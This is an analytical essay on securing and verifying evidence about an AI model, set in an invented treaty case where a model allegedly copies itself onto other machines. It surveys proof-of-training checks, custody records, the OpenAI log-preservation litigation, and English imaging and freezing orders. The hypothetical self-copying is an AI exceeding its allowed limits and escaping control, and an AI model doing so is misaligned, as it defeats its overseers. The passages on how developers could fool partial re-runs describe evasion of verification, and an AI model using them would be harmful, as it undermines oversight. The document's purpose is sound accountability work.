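Random checks often miss a brief intervention. In the *SciCheck* experiments, a single tampered segment had only a 1.5% to 12% chance of being selected for checking, which matters if the developer taught the behaviour in a short burst. A developer could also submit the checkpoints of a clean run with the weights of another model. Nguyen and colleagues note that hashes would prevent this if the verifier checked that each segment ends where the next begins and that the last ends at the submitted weights, but they left that step for later work. Their largest model had about 500,000 parameters, one two-millionth the size of the invented model.

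Su and colleagues worked with larger models and compared gradients, the corrections calculated during training, instead of weights. With commitments every 2,000 steps and 5% of the run repeated, their system added 14.3% to the computation. It falsely rejected under 0.5% of honest steps when the set-up stayed fixed, and at most 1.1% of honest intervals when they reused its tolerance on other data. It detected every attack they tried. At the same spacing, an older test based on the distance between weights missed every attack on one language model. But they studied fine-tuning, mostly of a small part of each model, and left out attacks on the optimizer's stored values.

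Repeating even a short stretch of a trillion-parameter training run would take a large computer. The 14-terabyte snapshot alone would fill the memory of 175 processors with 80 gigabytes each, and the developer would want those processors somewhere that neither side could steal from. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* estimated that partial re-running would take one to five years to develop, and a data centre that both sides trust would take one to six. Baker and colleagues say that detecting code and data designed to deceive a partial re-run is an open problem.

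### Signed build records

A developer could have a neutral party record the training as it happens. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that runs the training itself and produces an AI bill of materials, a structured list of everything that went into a model. The platform hashes the data, starting model and results, notes the settings and software, and signs the list with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the list came from the platform and hasn't been changed since. The list took about 0.4 seconds to produce, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes.

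The guarantee limits what users of this platform can do. They cannot run their own code, because unapproved code could falsify the record, and the prototype supports only simple classification and regression models. Anyone who stole the signing key could forge records. The platform would also record harmful data accurately without detecting that it was harmful. A frontier developer trains on its own machines with its own code, so it would normally sign its own bill of materials. The signature would show who made the statement and whether it had been changed since signing, but the statement could still be false.

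### What a late order can still secure

Most of the strong checks depend on something the developer or the chips did during training. An order made after a complaint can freeze only what already exists, which may not include hashes or chip snapshots from the training run. Without earlier commitments, a rich developer could even train a clean model from scratch and present its genuine transcript as the history of the accused model. An expert who repeated parts of that run would find nothing wrong, though a comparison with customers' records might still expose the substitution.

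Even a late order limits the time a developer has to fake a checkpoint. Training a convincing substitute for a trillion-parameter model would probably take at least weeks, so a developer that must lodge hashes of all its checkpoints within hours could use a substitute only if it had prepared one before the order arrived. The order also preserves the ordinary checkpoints, data and code, which experts can test for consistency with one another. For the successor model still in training, the panel could require commitments from the day of the order, which would allow the stronger checks on the later part of the run.

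Commitments made in advance require few resources compared with the tests they allow. The hashes of 200 checkpoints take up less than 13 kilobytes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* estimated that data centres could start keeping a registry of training transcripts in under a year, and Shavit suggested that companies start by voluntarily publishing hashed transcripts. If the treaty had required developers to submit a hash whenever they saved a checkpoint, the panel would have a dated list to check the developer's files against.

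### Chain of custody

Once the panel has a copy, it needs a chain of custody, which is a record of who held the evidence, when, and what they did to it. Shavit's plan for tracking chips from factory to owner makes the most recent holder responsible for any item that goes missing. This rule would also work for weights if both sides check the hashes at every transfer.

| Transfer | Who records it | What they record |
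|---|---|---|
| Copying from the developer's servers | The developer's engineer and the panel's expert | Source machine and folder, commands, file names and sizes, a hash of each file, start and finish times |
| Delivery to the custodian | The courier and the custodian | Serial numbers of the drives, seal numbers, time of arrival, hashes recomputed before the custodian signs |
| Storage | The custodian | Every entry to the room and every login, regular hash checks, any move to new drives |
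| Release for testing | The custodian and the receiving expert | The panel's permission, the files released, the hash of the working copy, the machine that will run it |
| Return or deletion | The expert and a witness | Which copies the expert returned or erased, how, and when |

If the hashes match when the drives reach the custodian but not when they leave, the files changed while the custodian had them. Experts should test a duplicate, so that a mistake cannot damage the sealed copy. If the developer encrypts the files before delivery, the engineer needs to record hashes from before and after encryption, because encryption changes the files. The custodian can then check the encrypted copy without being able to read it, and the expert can check the weights after decrypting them. The record should also name whoever holds the key.

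If a signature is missing later in the chain of custody, the gap can often be repaired, because anyone with access to the file can compute its hash again and compare it with the one lodged at the start. A gap before the first hash is much harder to repair because there is nothing to compare the file with. Records of who had access to the developer's servers and what they changed therefore need to be most detailed for the hours between the complaint and the first hash.

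## What happened when a US court ordered OpenAI to keep its logs?

Hashes and custody records help only if somebody has kept the files. In the United States, the duty to keep them begins without a court order, and a court adds an order when it doubts that the duty alone will be enough. The publishers' copyright suit against OpenAI has involved both. It gives the panel in the invented case a real example of what happens when a court tells a large AI developer to stop deleting logs.

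### The duty that starts without an order

American lawyers usually trace the modern litigation hold to *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a sex discrimination case that a trader, Laura Zubulake, brought against a bank. Backup tapes of emails had gone missing, and in 2003 Judge Shira Scheindlin ruled that the duty to keep them began when the bank reasonably anticipated a lawsuit. That was April 2001, about four months before Zubulake filed a formal complaint, because the people around her already expected her to sue. The hold need not cover every email, as OpenAI (2025) stressed in a brief of 23 May 2025, because a duty that broad would cripple a large business.

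If the invented treaty adopted this test, the developer's duty could begin before the panel had heard of the case. A message from one engineer warning another that the self-copying might lead to a complaint would probably be enough to trigger it.

If a party fails to preserve electronic evidence despite this duty, Rule 37(e) reserves the most severe sanctions for intentional loss. The other side must show that the loss was more likely than not intentional, according to a 2025 appeal decision cited in the publishers' motion for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

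Disobeying a court order falls under a different part of the rule, 37(b). The court can treat disputed facts as proved, bar the disobedient party from using certain evidence, or make it pay the other side's costs. The News Plaintiffs cite decisions in which New York courts required only ordinary negligence, not bad faith, for such sanctions. If they are right, the main legal advantage of an order over a hold is that the other side no longer has to prove what the company intended.

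### When a judge will add an order

US courts have no single test for granting a preservation order. In *Capricorn Power v. Siemens Westinghouse* (2004), a federal court in Pennsylvania weighed three factors:

1. how much reason the court has to fear that the evidence will disappear or deteriorate without an order;
2. whether the party asking for the order would suffer irreparable harm without it;
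3. whether the party holding the evidence is able to keep it, given the physical and financial burden.

A 30-day deletion schedule does much to satisfy the first two factors, even if the developer set it up in good faith, because the deleted logs may be impossible to recover. The parties then argue mostly about the burden of keeping the logs.

*In re Application of Chevron* (2010), a New York decision, appears to set a higher bar. Judge Lewis Kaplan wrote that courts should not ordinarily use this power without "some substantial basis" to believe the order would serve a useful purpose. OpenAI (2025) based its formal objection of 3 June 2025 on that sentence. It added that preservation must be proportionate, which means weighing the burden of keeping material against its likely contents.

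Courts had already dealt with short-lived data. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), film studios sued the operators of TorrentSpy, a website that helped people find pirated films. The site had switched off its server logging, so details of users' requests stayed only in working memory, where new data overwrote them after about six hours. The operators argued that they had never stored anything. A magistrate judge in California disagreed and ordered them to start saving the data, with users' internet addresses masked. She did not punish them for failing to save it earlier, because they had believed in good faith that they didn't have to.

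*Bunnell* is useful to a panel considering customers with zero data retention because it suggests that a judge can require a company to record data it would normally let vanish. But the judge in that case found that the burden was not undue, and OpenAI distinguished its own position on that basis. It preferred *Griffith v. TikTok* (2024), in which a California court declined to sanction TikTok for keeping a two-week deletion schedule during a lawsuit. Changing the schedule would have cost millions of dollars and raised privacy concerns, and TikTok had offered a sample of the data instead.

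### From a refusal to an order

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, and other publishers followed. They allege that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models, and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces those articles for users. The logs matter for the second allegation because they record what ChatGPT wrote.

In January 2024 the Times asked OpenAI to preserve records of users' requests and the models' output. OpenAI replied in February that keeping every ChatGPT conversation indefinitely would be disproportionate and infeasible, and it continued deleting conversations under its usual policy. OpenAI says the Times raised no objection for the next ten months, but the publishers point to an email the Times sent on 5 March 2024.

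The publishers took the matter to court in January 2025. Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused to order "wholesale preservation". She asked OpenAI whether it could instead set aside the chats that users had asked it to delete, or anonymise them, and whether any law prevented this. By May she had not received a satisfactory answer. By then the publishers had given her figures suggesting that the number of deleted chats was significant, and had accused OpenAI of deleting data in response to events in the lawsuit.

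On 13 May 2025, the court's two-page *Order* (Wang, 2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until further notice. The duty applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. OpenAI complained that the court had acted the day after the publishers filed their accusations, before it could respond. OpenAI later denied in a sworn statement that it had deleted anything because of the litigation.

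The order's wording was broad, but it concerned logs that OpenAI would otherwise delete, so it did not expressly require the company to record conversations it had never logged. At a hearing on 27 May, Wang confirmed that the order applied to the API and the consumer versions of ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025), she also tried to reassure users by saying repeatedly that their data would not become public and that the order was not permanent.

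### OpenAI's objections

OpenAI argued that the order made it break its promise to users that it would purge deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. People had relied on that promise when they confided in ChatGPT about their health, money and relationships, and they were not parties to the lawsuit. One user, a company called Spark Innovations, tried to join the case to protect its trade secrets, but the court refused on procedural grounds.

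OpenAI's second objection was the burden of complying. It said that preserving everything for every product would require rebuilding parts of its data infrastructure, which would take months of engineering time and cost an amount it redacted from the public filings. It took the steps it could take immediately, which preserved text prompts and outputs from consumer ChatGPT and the API, and the judge later accepted that the order required nothing more.

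OpenAI's strongest argument was that the extra data would add nothing. It already held tens of billions of conversations, far too many for anyone to read, so both sides would have to work from a sample. It said the publishers themselves estimated that only 0.006% of the conversations might be relevant. It compared the order to stopping every Gmail user from deleting any email in case some messages contained copied articles.

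OpenAI put the number of stored records at more than 60 billion, so 0.006% is more than 3.6 million records. Whether the deleted conversations differed from the rest matters more than how many there were. If they did not differ, OpenAI was right that a sample of the retained ones would serve just as well. Wang was concerned that they might. At the January hearing, she had asked what would happen if somebody used ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, heard about the lawsuit and then deleted the evidence.

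In a second *Order*, dated 16 May, Wang (2025) refused to reconsider but acknowledged that questions of relevance and proportionality remained open. She kept the duty in place and told the parties to come back with proposals, including a way to test whether the deleted chats were different. This reverses the sequence that OpenAI drew from *Chevron*, in which the party asking for preservation must first show that it would be useful. The reversal makes sense when data are disappearing daily, because a court can later lift an unnecessary preservation duty but can't restore deleted data. Users were still at risk in the meantime, because their deleted chats remained on OpenAI's servers, where a thief or another litigant might reach them.

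The judge's reasoning was weaker for the API. API customers could not choose individual logs to delete, so they could not have hidden evidence selectively. OpenAI made this point, but she kept the API in the order.

OpenAI then appealed to District Judge Sidney H. Stein, who oversees the case. He had to decide only whether the order was clearly wrong or contrary to law, not whether he would have made it himself. He upheld it on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

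The parties eventually tested the suspicion that had justified the order. OpenAI had offered two random samples, one of conversations it normally kept and one that also included conversations it would normally have deleted. The court endorsed the idea and the parties compared the samples, but the result is redacted in the publishers' public filing, so outsiders can't tell whether the suspicion was correct.

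### What OpenAI could stop keeping, and what it could not

OpenAI's ongoing duty to preserve new material lasted about four and a half months. The two sides agreed to end it, and the US District Court for the Southern District of New York approved their terms in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October. From 26 September 2025, OpenAI could again delete new material under its normal policies, but it still had to keep what it had already set aside under the preservation order.

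One large exception was that OpenAI did not have to keep the set-aside logs of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The parties gave no reason, though OpenAI had argued that blanket retention made it harder to comply with privacy laws around the world. A treaty panel could face the same problem. If the alleged self-copying happened on a customer's account in Germany, a similar exception would let the developer delete the most important log.

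The parties also agreed to replace the broad duty with a narrower one. OpenAI had searched for accounts connected with about 90 websites that the publishers named, most of them news sites judging by their names. It would continue to preserve those accounts' logs, wherever the requests came from. This resembles OpenAI's offer in May to keep the logs of any account the publishers could identify as relevant. The broad order was a stopgap while the parties worked out which accounts' logs to keep, but four and a half months is a long time for a stopgap that affected hundreds of millions of people.

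### The 20 million conversations

The dispute then moved from keeping logs to handing them over. The publishers wanted a sample of 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, while OpenAI argued for 20 million, citing cost. The publishers accepted the smaller number as a first step. OpenAI then refused to hand over the full 20 million, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to do so in November 2025.

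OpenAI (2025) argued in a memorandum of 10 December that the disclosure was too large to be proportionate. Judge Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He reasoned that users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, and he knew of no rule requiring a court to choose the least burdensome way of obtaining evidence.

OpenAI had already delivered the sample on 15 December, after removing personal details with an AI tool. The tool made more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per conversation by the judge's estimate, and Wang called the result "unusable". The publishers received a more readable version, their first usable sample, on 22 January 2026. This was a week before the deadline for gathering facts and more than eight months after the order to stop deleting the logs.

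The news organizations had also been asking for sanctions since at least January, according to Lidgett's *News Orgs. Want OpenAI Sanctioned In Copyright MDL* (2026). On 9 March Wang postponed that decision but ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter that stops its models from reproducing protected books and articles, so, unlike later logs, they could show how ChatGPT behaved without it.

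The News Plaintiffs describe these logs as two collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, from an internal OpenAI programme called Project Giraffe. By their account, OpenAI had assembled the larger one by June 2023, six months before the Times sued, and had already removed identifying details from it. If so, some of the most useful early evidence survived because engineers had copied it for their own work, not because of the litigation hold or the order. The panel should ask a developer early on what log collections its research and safety teams have made, since these may go back much further than the ordinary logs.

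### The sanctions motion

On 9 July 2026 the publishers filed the motion for sanctions. They asked the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to treat it as proved that ChatGPT's logs contain substantial reproduction of their articles. They also asked the judge to tell the jury this and to order OpenAI to pay their costs. The table compares their main allegations with OpenAI's positions in earlier filings and hearings.

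| Subject | What the publishers allege | What OpenAI has told the court |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats | After the lawsuit began, OpenAI destroyed billions of conversations that users had deleted or had chosen not to save. | It followed users' choices under a published policy, which it had explained to the Times's lawyers in February 2024. |
| Older logs | On at least 24 occasions OpenAI compressed tens of billions of conversations, which made them unsearchable. | It still has these conversations, but retrieving and decompressing them would be slow and expensive. |
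| API logs | OpenAI destroyed virtually all of them. | It keeps stored API logs for 30 days by default, and nothing suggests that they are relevant. |
| The sample | OpenAI deleted more than a million of the chosen conversations while the order was in force, and replaced another 731,402. | A processing error explains the 731,402 replacements. |
| Searching | OpenAI said that it had no means of searching the logs for the publishers' articles, when it had already done so. | The Giraffe analyses addressed a different, though closely related, question. |

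In its mid-August reply, OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). It said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on one of the largest and most complex productions of evidence in American litigation. It also argued that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were treating routine practices in heavily contested cases as misconduct (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). A spokesperson had already called the allegations "blatantly false" and an attempt to invade users' privacy (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*, 2026).

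Some of the publishers' claims look overstated. They say that OpenAI considered complying with the May order, decided that it would be hard and "took no steps". But in October 2025 the publishers signed an agreement about the separate data tables that OpenAI had created in response to that order. Their evidence for the claim is testimony from an OpenAI employee, Vincent Monaco. The public version redacts his answers, so he may have been talking about something narrower. The publishers also say that 10% of the sample, or more than two million conversations, was deleted or replaced. The total is nearer 9%, because the 731,402 replacements are about 3.7% of 20 million, not the 5% that the motion gives at one point.

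In February 2026 Wang said it was still at issue "how and whether" OpenAI had obeyed her order, given how explicit the order was. If OpenAI did delete more than a million conversations that the two sides had already chosen as evidence, its general policy on user deletions is a poor excuse, because it could have copied those conversations on the day they were picked. Whether it breached the order may depend on the dates. A deletion in August 2025 would have breached it, while one in October, after the ongoing duty had ended, might have breached only the general duty to keep evidence.

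Whether a loss of 5% matters depends on which conversations went missing. Suppose 0.006% of ordinary conversations are relevant, so a sample of 20 million would contain about 1,200 relevant ones. If the million missing conversations were ten times as likely to be relevant, the original sample would have contained about 1,740, and replacing the missing conversations with ordinary ones would reduce that count by nearly a third. If the missing conversations were typical, replacing them would make almost no difference. The tenfold figure is invented, but in 2025 the court ordered a comparison meant to provide the real figure.

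The court had apparently not ruled on the sanctions motion by autumn 2026. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* lists selected court filings up to 30 October 2026 and includes no decision on sanctions. On 2 November the publishers were also still waiting to hear whether the judge would decide the main copyright questions without a trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

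### Logs that survive but cannot be searched

The argument over compression will matter well beyond this case. Engineers compress old logs to save space, and they can do so without losing data. Rule 37(e) covers lost information that the party cannot restore or replace, so OpenAI has a reasonable argument that the rule doesn't apply to compressed logs. But if nobody could search a log before the deadline, it was little more use to the publishers than a deleted one.

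OpenAI keeps conversations in searchable tables for 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. In its brief of 23 May 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that it could run simple text searches on the most recent 30 days of conversations and had done so to find accounts related to the lawsuit. It denied that this meant it could search the full archive for millions of articles. The publishers replied that OpenAI could have searched for their articles in each month's conversations before deleting or compressing them.

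Searching the logs month by month would have been much easier than reopening the archive, although matching every article is a bigger job than looking for a few sentences. A panel that acted within the first 30 days could require a copy of the searchable tables and avoid most of this argument. A panel that acted later would need to know how the developer stores old logs to judge what "keep" would mean in practice. It would also need someone other than the developer to check that information, because the New York court spent two years relying largely on OpenAI's own account of what its systems could do.

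Evidence can also be lost from the machines on which the other side inspects it. In November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased programs and search results that the publishers' experts had saved on one of the machines OpenAI provided for examining training data. The publishers treated this as a serious loss. OpenAI blamed a setup change that the Times had requested, and said the experts could run their searches again. OpenAI has also accused the Times of deleting evidence of the newspaper's own use of OpenAI's models. A preservation order in an AI case may therefore need to bind the accuser as well as the developer.

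### Early copies, and the missing weights

In October 2026 a federal judge in California took a different approach to preservation, ordering OpenAI to hand over some documents on an accelerated timetable. Apple had sued OpenAI, alleging that it used former Apple employees to obtain secret information, and the judge called Apple's concerns about the preservation of some evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. Early disclosure protects evidence because the other side keeps its own copy even if the original is later deleted. It would suit system prompts, emails and test results, but it would suit weights much less well, because giving a developer's most valuable asset to its accuser creates a new risk.

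The order of 13 May 2025 did not mention weights, checkpoints or training data. OpenAI could still retrain, replace or delete a model, unless the general duty to keep relevant evidence prevented this. Training records became a separate source of conflict. According to the News Plaintiffs, authors suing OpenAI in the same group of cases planned their own motion over its alleged destruction of data related to books.

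An order limited to logs made sense for the publishers' claim about ChatGPT's answers, because someone can use the 2023 logs to count how often ChatGPT reproduced news articles that year without running the model. The invented panel would also need the weights to run the tests described earlier.

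## Could a court have weights copied, seized or frozen?

The New York order covered logs but not OpenAI's weights. English courts have two stronger tools, the search order and the freezing order, both of which the Court of Appeal approved in 1975. Judges have since developed the imaging order, a less intrusive alternative to the search order, which suits weights better than either of the older orders.

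### The order in Anton Piller

Anton Piller, a German company, made electric motors and generators, including a frequency converter for IBM's computers. In October 1975 two managers at its British agent, Manufacturing Processes, told Piller that the agent was secretly sending Piller's drawings to other German firms so that they could copy its machines. The managers had documents to support this. Piller was about to launch a new converter and expected a copy to ruin the market for it. It also feared that the agent would burn the papers or send them abroad as soon as it learned of a lawsuit.

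The first judge banned the agent from copying the machines but refused to let Piller's people in to look for papers. He thought such an order might become "an instrument of oppression" when a rich claimant faced a small defendant. The Court of Appeal heard only Piller's side, in private, and disagreed. Lord Denning explained in *Anton Piller KG v Manufacturing Processes Ltd & Ors* (1975) that the order required the defendant to give permission for the search. It was not a search warrant, and nobody could use it to force a door. A defendant who refused risked being punished for contempt of court and having the judge draw an adverse inference at trial.

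Lord Justice Ormrod set three conditions:

1. The claimant has an extremely strong case on the evidence so far.
2. The actual or potential damage to the claimant is very serious.
3. There is clear evidence that the defendant has incriminating documents or things, and a real possibility that the defendant will destroy them before both sides can attend a hearing.

The danger of destruction is also the reason for acting without notice, because a warning would give the defendant time to destroy the evidence. Denning added that the inspection should do no real harm to the defendant or its case. This condition is hard to meet with weights, because anyone who leaves with a usable copy has the developer's most valuable asset.

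Piller's lawyers got into the building, but one director was out of the country with one of the most important files. The lawyers later told the court they were not satisfied that the file had come back intact. A visit to an AI developer's offices could easily miss the weights in the same way, because they are probably in a data centre somewhere else.

### How the courts dealt with abuse

Claimants were soon applying for these orders often, and some used them to ruin competitors. Arnold (2020), in *TBD v Simons*, recounts three notorious cases, including *Columbia v Robinson*, in which film companies obtained an order against a video pirate who also ran a lawful business. Their solicitors took material that the order did not cover and lost some of it. The business closed, as the companies had intended, and the judge awarded the pirate's side £10,000.

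In *Lock v Beswick*, a maker of metal detectors got a court order allowing it to search the homes of former employees and remove a competitor's drawings and prototypes. Mr Justice Hoffmann cancelled the order. He pointed out that people who misuse confidential information will not necessarily destroy documents that a court has ordered them to preserve, so a judge should consider milder measures first. In *Universal Thermosensors v Hibben*, the order let the claimant's managing director go through all of a rival company's documents.

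The judge in *Hibben* endorsed a remedy proposed by the academic Martin Dockray and Hugh Laddie, the barrister who had won the order for Piller. An experienced independent solicitor would deliver the order, supervise the search and report to the court. The standard form of order required this from 1994. Parliament gave the orders a statutory basis in 1997, and new court rules then renamed them search orders.

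The current rules are in the Civil Procedure Rule Committee's *The Civil Procedure (Amendment) Rules 2025*, which came into force on 6 April 2025. The rewrite was not meant to change the substance of the law much, according to LexisNexis' *Interim and final injunctions*, so older judgments are still the best guide to when a judge will make an order. The supervising solicitor must come from outside the claimant's law firm. The claimant must give sworn evidence, including evidence of how likely the material is to disappear without an order.

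Under the Ministry of Justice's *Model for a Search and Imaging Order* (2025), the supervising solicitor explains the order in everyday language before anyone searches. The defendant can ask for a delay of up to two hours to get legal advice, and can set aside documents that may be legally privileged or incriminating. Anyone who could profit from what they see should join the search party only if their presence is essential. The solicitor reports to the judge, normally within 48 hours of the search, and both sides attend a hearing a week or two after the order.

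Since the judge hears only one side at first, the claimant must also reveal the points against its own case. Mondaq's *High Court discharges freezing and imaging orders* describes a case in which two American companies, J&J Snack Foods and ICEE, had obtained a worldwide freezing order and an imaging order against Ralph Peters & Sons. The High Court cancelled both orders because the companies had not made full disclosure.

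### Copying first and inspecting later

The Court of Appeal based its approach to imaging orders on the fact that a computer expert can copy a whole drive without reading anything, whereas someone searching a filing cabinet has to read the papers to know which ones to take.

In *TBD v Simons*, a maker of baggage trolleys and similar equipment for the aviation industry accused a former employee, Andrew Simons, and the competitor he had joined of using its designs. In 2018 TBD obtained an order that combined a traditional search with the copying of computers. Its solicitors then had the copies searched with keywords that Simons had objected to, and used what they found to expand the claim and to write to outsiders, including the airline Ryanair. The Court of Appeal held that the order had allowed them to keep the documents safe but not to read them, and that the breaches were very serious.

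Arnold said that in future, a judge who is asked for both kinds of order should consider imaging first and, if it is justified, presume that a traditional search is unnecessary. Except in rare cases, the expert should then hold the copies unread until both sides have appeared in court. After that, the defendant would normally pick out the relevant documents itself, as in any other lawsuit. If the claimant is to search the copies, the two sides must agree on the method or the court must approve it.

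According to Jennings, de Jongh and Oakley in *Search and imaging orders*, a model imaging order followed in 2022 in response to the judgment. Under the current version, an independent IT expert makes two copies and holds them for the court. The claimant cannot open them without the court's permission. The defendant must give the expert access to physical devices, online accounts and cloud services, and must hand over passwords and security codes.

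This separation suits weights better than it suits most documents. An expert who copies a laptop may see a private message, but nobody learns anything by looking at 2 terabytes of numbers. To inspect a model, an expert has to run it, which requires suitable processors and a decision about what to ask it. The panel in the invented case could therefore copy the weights on the first day and spend months settling who may test them and how. English rules already allow something like this testing, because a court can order an experiment on property in question in a claim. It is less certain whether weights count as property, since English judges have been reluctant to treat pure information as property.

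A 2025 dispute over furniture insurance illustrates why copying data should be kept separate from deciding who may see it. Smith (2025), in *Acasta European Insurance Company Limited v Emmiera Group Limited*, made an imaging order against a company that handled claims for an insurer. The insurer suspected fraud, and one customer's damaged sofa had generated 15 separate claims. Experts would bring a mobile imaging unit to the company's premises, copy the servers and the devices of about ten employees, and return each device. The judge accepted that most of the data would probably be irrelevant, but he allowed the broad copying because another judge would later decide what the insurer could see, which might be a tiny part of the data.

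Six weeks later, in a second *Acasta European Insurance Company Limited v Emmiera Group Limited* judgment, Halpern (2025) heard from both sides and was much less impressed by the fraud allegations. The insurer had been alarmed that the company had closed 5,826 claims within 48 hours of opening them. The company's spreadsheet of these claims marked only seven as linked to fraud, but the first judge had not seen it. Halpern refused a request for five years of emails and messages, which he called "pure fishing". The copies still stayed locked away until trial, as both sides had agreed. Although the first judge had acted on incomplete information, this had not led to the insurer reading the defendant's files. If the panel made a similar mistake about weights, a sealed copy would do far less damage than one the complainant could use.

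### How strong the case must be

Lawyers disagree about how much a claimant must prove to get an imaging order. *Imaging Orders in UK Employment Disputes* (2026) describes a threshold close to the one in *Anton Piller*, under which the claimant must show a strong case, very serious damage and clear evidence of incriminating material. Suspicion alone would not be enough. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes a Commercial Court judgment that applied a less strict test than the one for search orders.

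Smith took a position between these. He said that the basic requirement is only a serious issue to be tried, although he was highly confident in the claimant's case. He considered the risk of destruction critical, and required the documents to be relevant but not necessarily incriminating. So if the model in the invented case has never copied itself, the panel would have just as much reason to preserve the weights, because they would help to clear the developer.

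A claimant does not always need to surprise the other side. In *Darchem Engineering Limited v Andrew Richardson* (O'Mahony, 2025), the court made an imaging order at a hearing where both sides were present. The complaint in the invented case might well be public before the panel acts, so a secret application could achieve little. The panel would do better to ask for a copy within hours than to spend weeks preparing a surprise visit while logs expire.

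### Where the model order would need changes

The English model order forbids the defendant to use the devices and accounts concerned until the expert has finished copying. This is a small inconvenience when the device is a phone, but it would take a popular model's service offline if the order covered the servers that run it.

At half a gigabyte per second, an expert would need nearly eight hours to copy one full training snapshot of the invented model. Copying 200 would take about 65 days through one connection and a little over three days through twenty, which is still a long time to shut down a data centre. The panel should therefore let the developer keep using the machines during the copying, but forbid deletion and overwriting. The English rules permit such changes if the applicant points them out to the judge.

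The other problem is that imaging copies everything. That was tolerable in *Acasta*, which involved the devices of about ten people. A developer's servers may hold the conversations of hundreds of millions of users, and a complete copy would put them all at risk even if nobody had permission to read it. The panel should list the folders and databases it needs, but it can do so only if the developer or an insider tells it where they are.

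### Seizure rules in Europe, the WTO and the United States

Other legal systems also let courts secure evidence without warning the defendant. The table compares three sets of rules. TRIPS is the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property.

| Rule | What the applicant must show | What the court can order | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Enforcement Directive (2004), Article 7 | Reasonably available evidence that someone has infringed an intellectual property right or is about to | A detailed description, samples or seizure of the goods, and in suitable cases of the equipment and documents behind them | The applicant must sue by a deadline, which is 20 working days or 31 calendar days, whichever is longer, unless the court sets another |
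| TRIPS (1994), Article 50 | Reasonably available evidence of the right and of its infringement | Prompt measures to stop infringement or preserve evidence | The same deadline |
| US trade secrets law, 18 USC 1836 (seizure power added in 2016) | Among other things, that the claim is likely to succeed and that the defendant would evade an ordinary order and hide or destroy the material | Seizure, in extraordinary circumstances, of property needed to stop a trade secret from spreading | The court keeps the material and holds a hearing within seven days |

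The most useful measure in the EU rule may be the detailed description. In France, which had such a procedure long before the directive, a bailiff can visit a company with an expert and write down what is there without taking anything. For AI evidence, the bailiff could record file names, sizes, dates and hashes, so the developer would keep its weights but could not swap them unnoticed.

The TRIPS treaty requires each member government to give its own judges the power to preserve evidence. A red-line treaty could do the same. The panel could then ask a local court to act and would not need its own officers in every country.

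The American rule is mainly designed to stop a secret from leaking. Law enforcement officers carry out the seizure, and the applicant may not take part. Until the hearing, nobody may connect a seized storage device to a network unless both sides consent. Anyone who holds weights for an adjudicator should follow the same practice. But seizure is a poor way to preserve weights if the officers take the only copy, because that stops the developer's work without improving the evidence.

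All three rules protect the owners of intellectual property. Someone who complains that a model copies itself onto other machines is usually not trying to protect a patent, copyright or trade secret, so the panel probably could not apply these rules directly, though it could imitate them.

### The freezing order

The owners of a ship called the *Mareva* had hired it out to a company that paid the first instalments and then stopped, although it had money in a London bank from hiring the ship on to someone else. The owners expected the company to move that money abroad before they could win their case. In 1975 the Court of Appeal ordered the company not to, breaking with a long-standing rule that creditors could not have a debtor's property frozen until they had won.

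To get a freezing order, a claimant now has to show a good arguable case and a real risk of dissipation, meaning a risk that the defendant will move or hide assets without justification and leave a judgment unpaid. The first test is fairly easy to pass because the Court of Appeal, in *Dos Santos v Unitel* (2024), equated it with a serious issue to be tried. The second requires solid evidence about the particular defendant, and wealth or foreign bank accounts alone aren't enough.

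The order is effective largely because of the banks. It is addressed to the defendant, but a bank that has notice of it and knowingly lets the defendant's money leave the account can be in contempt of court. A bank that is merely careless faces less serious consequences. In 2006 the House of Lords held that Barclays did not have to compensate the customs authority that had obtained freezing orders against two of its customers, even though the bank had notice of the orders and still let more than £2 million leave their accounts.

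A freezing order is not meant to put the defendant out of business, so the usual terms let a company trade in the ordinary way and pay its debts and lawyers. The claimant gives an undertaking in damages, which is a promise to compensate the defendant if the court later decides that it should.

English courts can also freeze assets abroad. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee's definition of a freezing order includes a ban on dealing with assets "whether located within the jurisdiction or not". The defendant must obey the order everywhere, but a foreign bank with no presence in England can generally ignore it until a court in the bank's own country enforces it.

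American federal courts have much less power to freeze assets before judgment. In *Grupo Mexicano* (1999), investment funds held unpaid notes from a Mexican company that was giving its remaining assets to other creditors. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a federal judge could not freeze a defendant's assets to protect an ordinary claim for money damages. The majority reasoned that English courts of equity had no such power in 1789, when Congress created the federal courts, and that only Congress could add it. The dissenting justices replied that the law should adapt now that debtors can send assets abroad almost instantly.

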